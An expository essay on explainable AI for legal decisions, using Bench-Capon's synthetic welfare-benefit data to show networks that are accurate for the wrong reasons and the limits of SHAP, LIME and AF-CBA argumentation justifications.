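A user study that counts how many wrong outputs people reject cannot expose a classifier that gives the right output for the wrong reason, since nobody would want to reject that output. Such a classifier may go wrong later, in a case where the right reason leads to a different outcome. Data generated from known rules helps researchers find out what a classifier relies on. In 1993 Bench-Capon made up the rules for a fictional welfare benefit and generated applicants from them, and researchers still use his design.

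### Six conditions for a benefit

The benefit covers the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, document the data. An applicant is eligible if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The applicant is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man).
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
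3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features determine eligibility. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether a neural network would learn to ignore them. He expected the sixth condition to be the hardest to learn, because a short distance to the hospital counts in favor of an in-patient's spouse but against an out-patient's. A later program that mined rules from the data had trouble with this condition. Another program reached high accuracy with rules that did not mention contributions.

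### High accuracy with two conditions missing

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software. They trained small neural networks on 2,400 or 50,000 applicants, half of them eligible, and ran everything 50 times with newly generated data. They generated the ineligible applicants in two ways. In the ordinary data, each ineligible applicant fails a chosen condition and has random values for everything else, so most fail several conditions. In the single-failure data, each fails exactly one condition.

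They then built a special test for the distance condition. Every applicant in it meets the other five conditions, while distance and patient type vary over their full ranges, so a network can do well only if it has learned how those two features work together. A similar test covers age and gender. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of networks with one hidden layer. Networks with two or three hidden layers did about as well.

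| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The network trained on 2,400 ordinary applicants was right 99% of the time on new applicants of the same kind, but it did no better than chance on the distance test. On the age test it scored below the 57.5% that a program would get by refusing everybody.

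Learning these conditions could improve the network's accuracy on the ordinary data only slightly. Under the published formulas, about one in 187 applicants generated to fail on distance meets all five other conditions. A training set of 2,400 therefore contains, on average, about one applicant ruled out by distance alone, while the single-failure set contains 200. Bench-Capon had found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of his ordinary applicants correctly.

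The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues generated data without the noise or the other four conditions, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on both special tests, even with ordinary training data.

With 50,000 applicants, the network trained on ordinary data scored slightly higher on the ordinary test than the one trained on single failures. Anyone who chose between them by that score would pick the network that gets more than a third of the distance test wrong. This could matter in practice, because people who apply for a benefit presumably meet most of its conditions, so real refusals may look more like the single-failure data.

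The same thing happened with a real law. Under Dutch tort law, people must repair the damage they cause only if, among other things, the act can be imputed to them through fault, law or common opinion. The researchers trained networks on 500 generated cases that covered about a third of all possible combinations of facts. The networks were right about 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary tests. On a test of imputability they scored 91% to 94%, but the condition holds in 87.5% of the test cases, so they got roughly half to three-quarters of the remaining cases wrong.

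In a 2023 follow-up, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases about the right to a fair trial from a model designed by legal experts. In this model, a violation requires all five issues to be present. The networks had an MCC of 0.99 on ordinary cases but only 0.93 and 0.95 on tests of the two most complex issues. Training on cases in which only one issue was absent raised the lower scores to 0.98 and 0.99. This training also helped when data were scarce or moderately inconsistent, but the researchers had to know the issues to generate the cases for it.

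*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tests language models on puzzles about witnesses who contradict each other. It generates the puzzles from graphs of attacking arguments and can make them harder step by step. The models of the time often failed even simple puzzles. Today's models are much stronger, so those results are a poor guide to their abilities.

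### The right features, used wrongly

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that weight features by importance, to the welfare networks. SHAP exposed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary applicants. Gender and patient type were not among the 20 most important features, and distance scored no higher than the noise.

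The network trained on 50,000 ordinary applicants scored only 64% on the distance test, but SHAP gave high scores to both patient type and distance, so a user would conclude that the network had learned the distance condition. The network used the right features but combined them wrongly, and a list of important features does not show how they are combined.

This also limits how much AF-CBA can gain from the preferences that Peters and colleagues mine with SHAP, because SHAP scores can look right even when the classifier is wrong.

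### Two networks, one justification

The basic version of AF-CBA uses no information about the classifier except its output. Suppose two welfare offices have the same file of past decisions but different networks, one of which has learned the distance condition while the other ignores it. Both networks output "eligible" for the same applicant. The two justifications must then be identical:

1. The precedents that the players can cite come from the file, which is the same.
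2. The relevant differences depend on the facts of the two cases, the tendencies and the outcome, which are also the same.
3. The possible attacks and replies depend on those differences and on the accepted compensations, which somebody fixes before the game.
4. Each network contributes only its output, and the two outputs agree.

In symbols, let *J*(*B*, *T*, *S*, *f*, *o*) be the set of winning strategies for a case base *B*, tendencies *T*, accepted compensations *S*, facts *f* and outcome *o*. For two networks *N₁* and *N₂*,

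if *N₁*(*f*) = *N₂*(*f*), then *J*(*B*, *T*, *S*, *f*, *N₁*(*f*)) = *J*(*B*, *T*, *S*, *f*, *N₂*(*f*)).

This is an argument from the definitions, not an experimental result, because Steging and colleagues did not run AF-CBA on their networks. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* also states that an explanation "can fully deviate" from how the classifier works.

Based on the accuracies in the table, the two networks trained on 50,000 applicants misclassify about 0.2% and 0.4% of ordinary applicants, so they must agree on at least 99.4%. With a shared case base, each of those applicants would get the same justification from either network. For the few applicants on whom the networks disagree, PRO can normally defend either output, because PRO almost always wins the basic game.

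If each network's own training data serve as its case base, the two justifications can differ, but only because the files differ. The training data are also a poor source of cases illustrating a condition that the network failed to learn from them. Among 2,400 ordinary applicants, OPP can cite about one refusal in which distance was the only problem.

### What the classifier's own outputs add

The argument changes if the precedents are the classifier's own earlier outputs, because its errors then enter the case base. A network that ignores distance will approve a claim from a woman who lives 20 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient. Her case becomes a precedent, and a user who knows the 50-mile rule can spot the mistake when PRO cites her case.

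Such precedents would be rare, however, because only about one ordinary applicant in 2,200 fails on distance alone. If the two large networks each labelled the same 1,000 ordinary applicants, at most about six labels would differ on average, and a user would notice only if one of those applicants came up in a dispute. Two networks that have agreed on every earlier applicant still get identical justifications, even if they would label the next one differently.

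A user who can submit invented applicants need not wait for a revealing case. They can take an approved applicant who lives 20 miles from an in-patient, change "in-patient" to "out-patient" and see whether the output changes. HYPO varied the facts of a case in a similar way, but none of AF-CBA's moves does. The distance test is a systematic version of the user's check. Both checks require somebody to suspect that patient type changes the effect of distance.

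### When distance counts both ways

AF-CBA also has trouble when the classifier has learned the rules perfectly. The following four applicants meet the first five conditions, and each decision is correct.

| Applicant | The patient is | Miles to the hospital | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | an in-patient | 20 | granted |
| Ned | an in-patient | 80 | refused |
| Olga | an out-patient | 20 | refused |
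| Paul | an out-patient | 80 | granted |

AF-CBA needs one tendency for distance and one for patient type, which leaves four combinations. Each makes two pairs of correct decisions look contradictory:

| What favours a grant | Apparent contradictions |
|---|---|
| short distance, in-patient | Ned and Olga each had a stronger case than Paul, who got a grant. |
| short distance, out-patient | Olga had a stronger case than Mia and Paul, who both got a grant. |
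| long distance, in-patient | Ned had a stronger case than Mia and Paul, who both got a grant. |
| long distance, out-patient | Ned and Olga each had a stronger case than Mia, who got a grant. |

Under any of these combinations, deleting one case would make the file consistent, but that would discard a correct decision. Treating patient type as an unordered category does not solve the problem either, because Olga still has a stronger case than Paul if short distances favour a grant, and Ned has a stronger case than Mia if long distances do.

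The usual ways of setting tendencies from data don't work for distance. A short distance helps about as many applicants as it hurts, so its correlation with eligibility is close to zero, and whether that correlation is positive or negative is due to chance. Logistic regression, which Peters and colleagues still used in August 2026, has the same problem because it gives distance a single weight for all applicants.

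Suppose Rosa meets the first five conditions and lives 30 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient, so the office should refuse her. A network that ignores distance outputs "eligible". If the program treats short distances and in-patients as favouring a grant, PRO can cite Paul, and OPP cannot point to a relevant difference, because Rosa lives closer to the hospital than he does. OPP can cite Olga, whose case forces a refusal, but PRO can answer this counterexample in the usual way. If there is no case like Olga's on file, the dispute ends after one move. The wrong output then gets the strongest kind of justification AF-CBA can give, with no assumptions for the user to question, and the correct refusal would conflict with precedent.

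Using the classifier's own outputs as precedents makes this worse. A classifier that ignored distance but applied the other five conditions perfectly would never produce a contradiction under suitable tendencies, because each of those conditions always counts in the same direction. A classifier that correctly applied all six would produce contradictions like the four above, so its precedents would look less consistent to the user than the faulty classifier's.

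AA-CBR can handle these four applicants because it does not use tendencies. If its features are "out-patient" and "at least 50 miles" and its default is a grant, Mia's case matches the default because she has neither feature. Ned and Olga are exceptions to the default, and Paul is an exception to both, so AA-CBR predicts a refusal for Rosa. But someone has to supply the 50-mile cut-off first. Paulino-Passos and Toni tested AA-CBR on 2,000 applicants from this data but measured only its accuracy, and left a thorough evaluation of its reasons for other work.

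### Interactions that only waste precedents

Features can depend on each other without causing contradictions. Gender matters in the welfare data only between the ages of 60 and 64, when women qualify and men do not. Being a woman never counts against an applicant, so "female" can have a fixed tendency towards a grant.

The drawback is that some good precedents become weaker. If a woman of 70 received the benefit, a man of 70 with otherwise identical facts should receive it too. But AF-CBA treats his gender as a relevant difference, so PRO has to find something that makes up for it or claim without a reason that it does not matter. A user who does not know the rule cannot tell that OPP's objection has no legal merit.

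Prakken and Ratsma's purple mushroom is an example of this milder problem, provided colour makes no difference to small mushrooms. If purple counted against small mushrooms and in favour of large ones, it would cause the same contradictions as hospital distance.

### Features with a best value in the middle

A single feature can cause contradictions if a middle value is best. Suppose patients with systolic blood pressures of 80 and 170 are ill, and a patient at 120 is healthy. If higher pressure counts towards illness, the patient at 80 forces the outcome "ill" for the patient at 120. If lower pressure counts towards illness, the patient at 170 forces the same outcome. Either way, the healthy patient's actual outcome contradicts a precedent.

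Replacing blood pressure with its distance from 120 makes the three cases consistent, but it also makes a pressure of 80 equivalent to one of 160. A patient with dangerously low pressure could then serve as a precedent for a patient with high pressure, although the two may have quite different illnesses. Two separate dimensions, "points below normal" and "points above normal", avoid this but make the comparison longer. Someone also has to decide what is normal, which may depend on the patient's age. Prakken and Ratsma leave it to future research to determine how serious this limitation is in practice.

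### Repairs and what they cost

The same approach works for hospital distance. An analyst can replace patient type and distance with one combined factor, "lives on the right side of the 50-mile limit for this type of patient". Mia and Paul have this factor and Ned and Olga do not, so the contradictions disappear. Olga's case now forces a refusal for Rosa, which is the correct outcome. The factor is easy to read, but only an analyst who already knows the rule can write it. An office that knows its rules has little need for a classifier to apply them.

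A program could instead try every pair of features. The twelve relevant features form 66 pairs, and all 64 features form 2,016. Most of these combinations would mean nothing to a reader, and each additional feature makes it less likely that one case is at least as strong as another in every respect. The 52 noise features alone would prevent almost any precedent from forcing an outcome, because the chance that one random applicant is at least as strong as another on all of them is less than one in a quadrillion.

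Another option is to compare applicants only with others whose spouse is the same type of patient, and to let the tendency of distance differ between the two groups. The user could then easily follow the explanation that Rosa was compared with other spouses of out-patients, for whom a longer distance is better. But each split roughly halves the available precedents, so ten splits would leave about one in a thousand.

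Conditional preferences, which say when one difference outweighs another, solve only part of the problem. Suppose the program treats short distances as favouring a grant, and an applicant lives 90 miles from an out-patient. OPP objects that Paul lived closer, and an expert can supply a rule that a longer distance does not count against the spouses of out-patients. But in Rosa's case the program wrongly treats her shorter distance as an advantage, so OPP has no objection for a preference to resolve, and Paul's case still forces a grant. Correcting this would require making the tendency itself conditional. Peters and colleagues already call their procedure for mining conditional preferences "arguably rather complex", and conditional tendencies would give the user more rules to check.

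An expert can also correct a classifier's reasons directly. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* describes an earlier experiment by Možina, Žabkar, Bench-Capon and Bratko, in which a program learned readable rules from the welfare data and an expert explained why its decisions on six applicants were wrong. The revised rules were highly accurate, and their only flaw was a slightly wrong threshold for distance. This worked because the expert could read the rules and knew the right answers.
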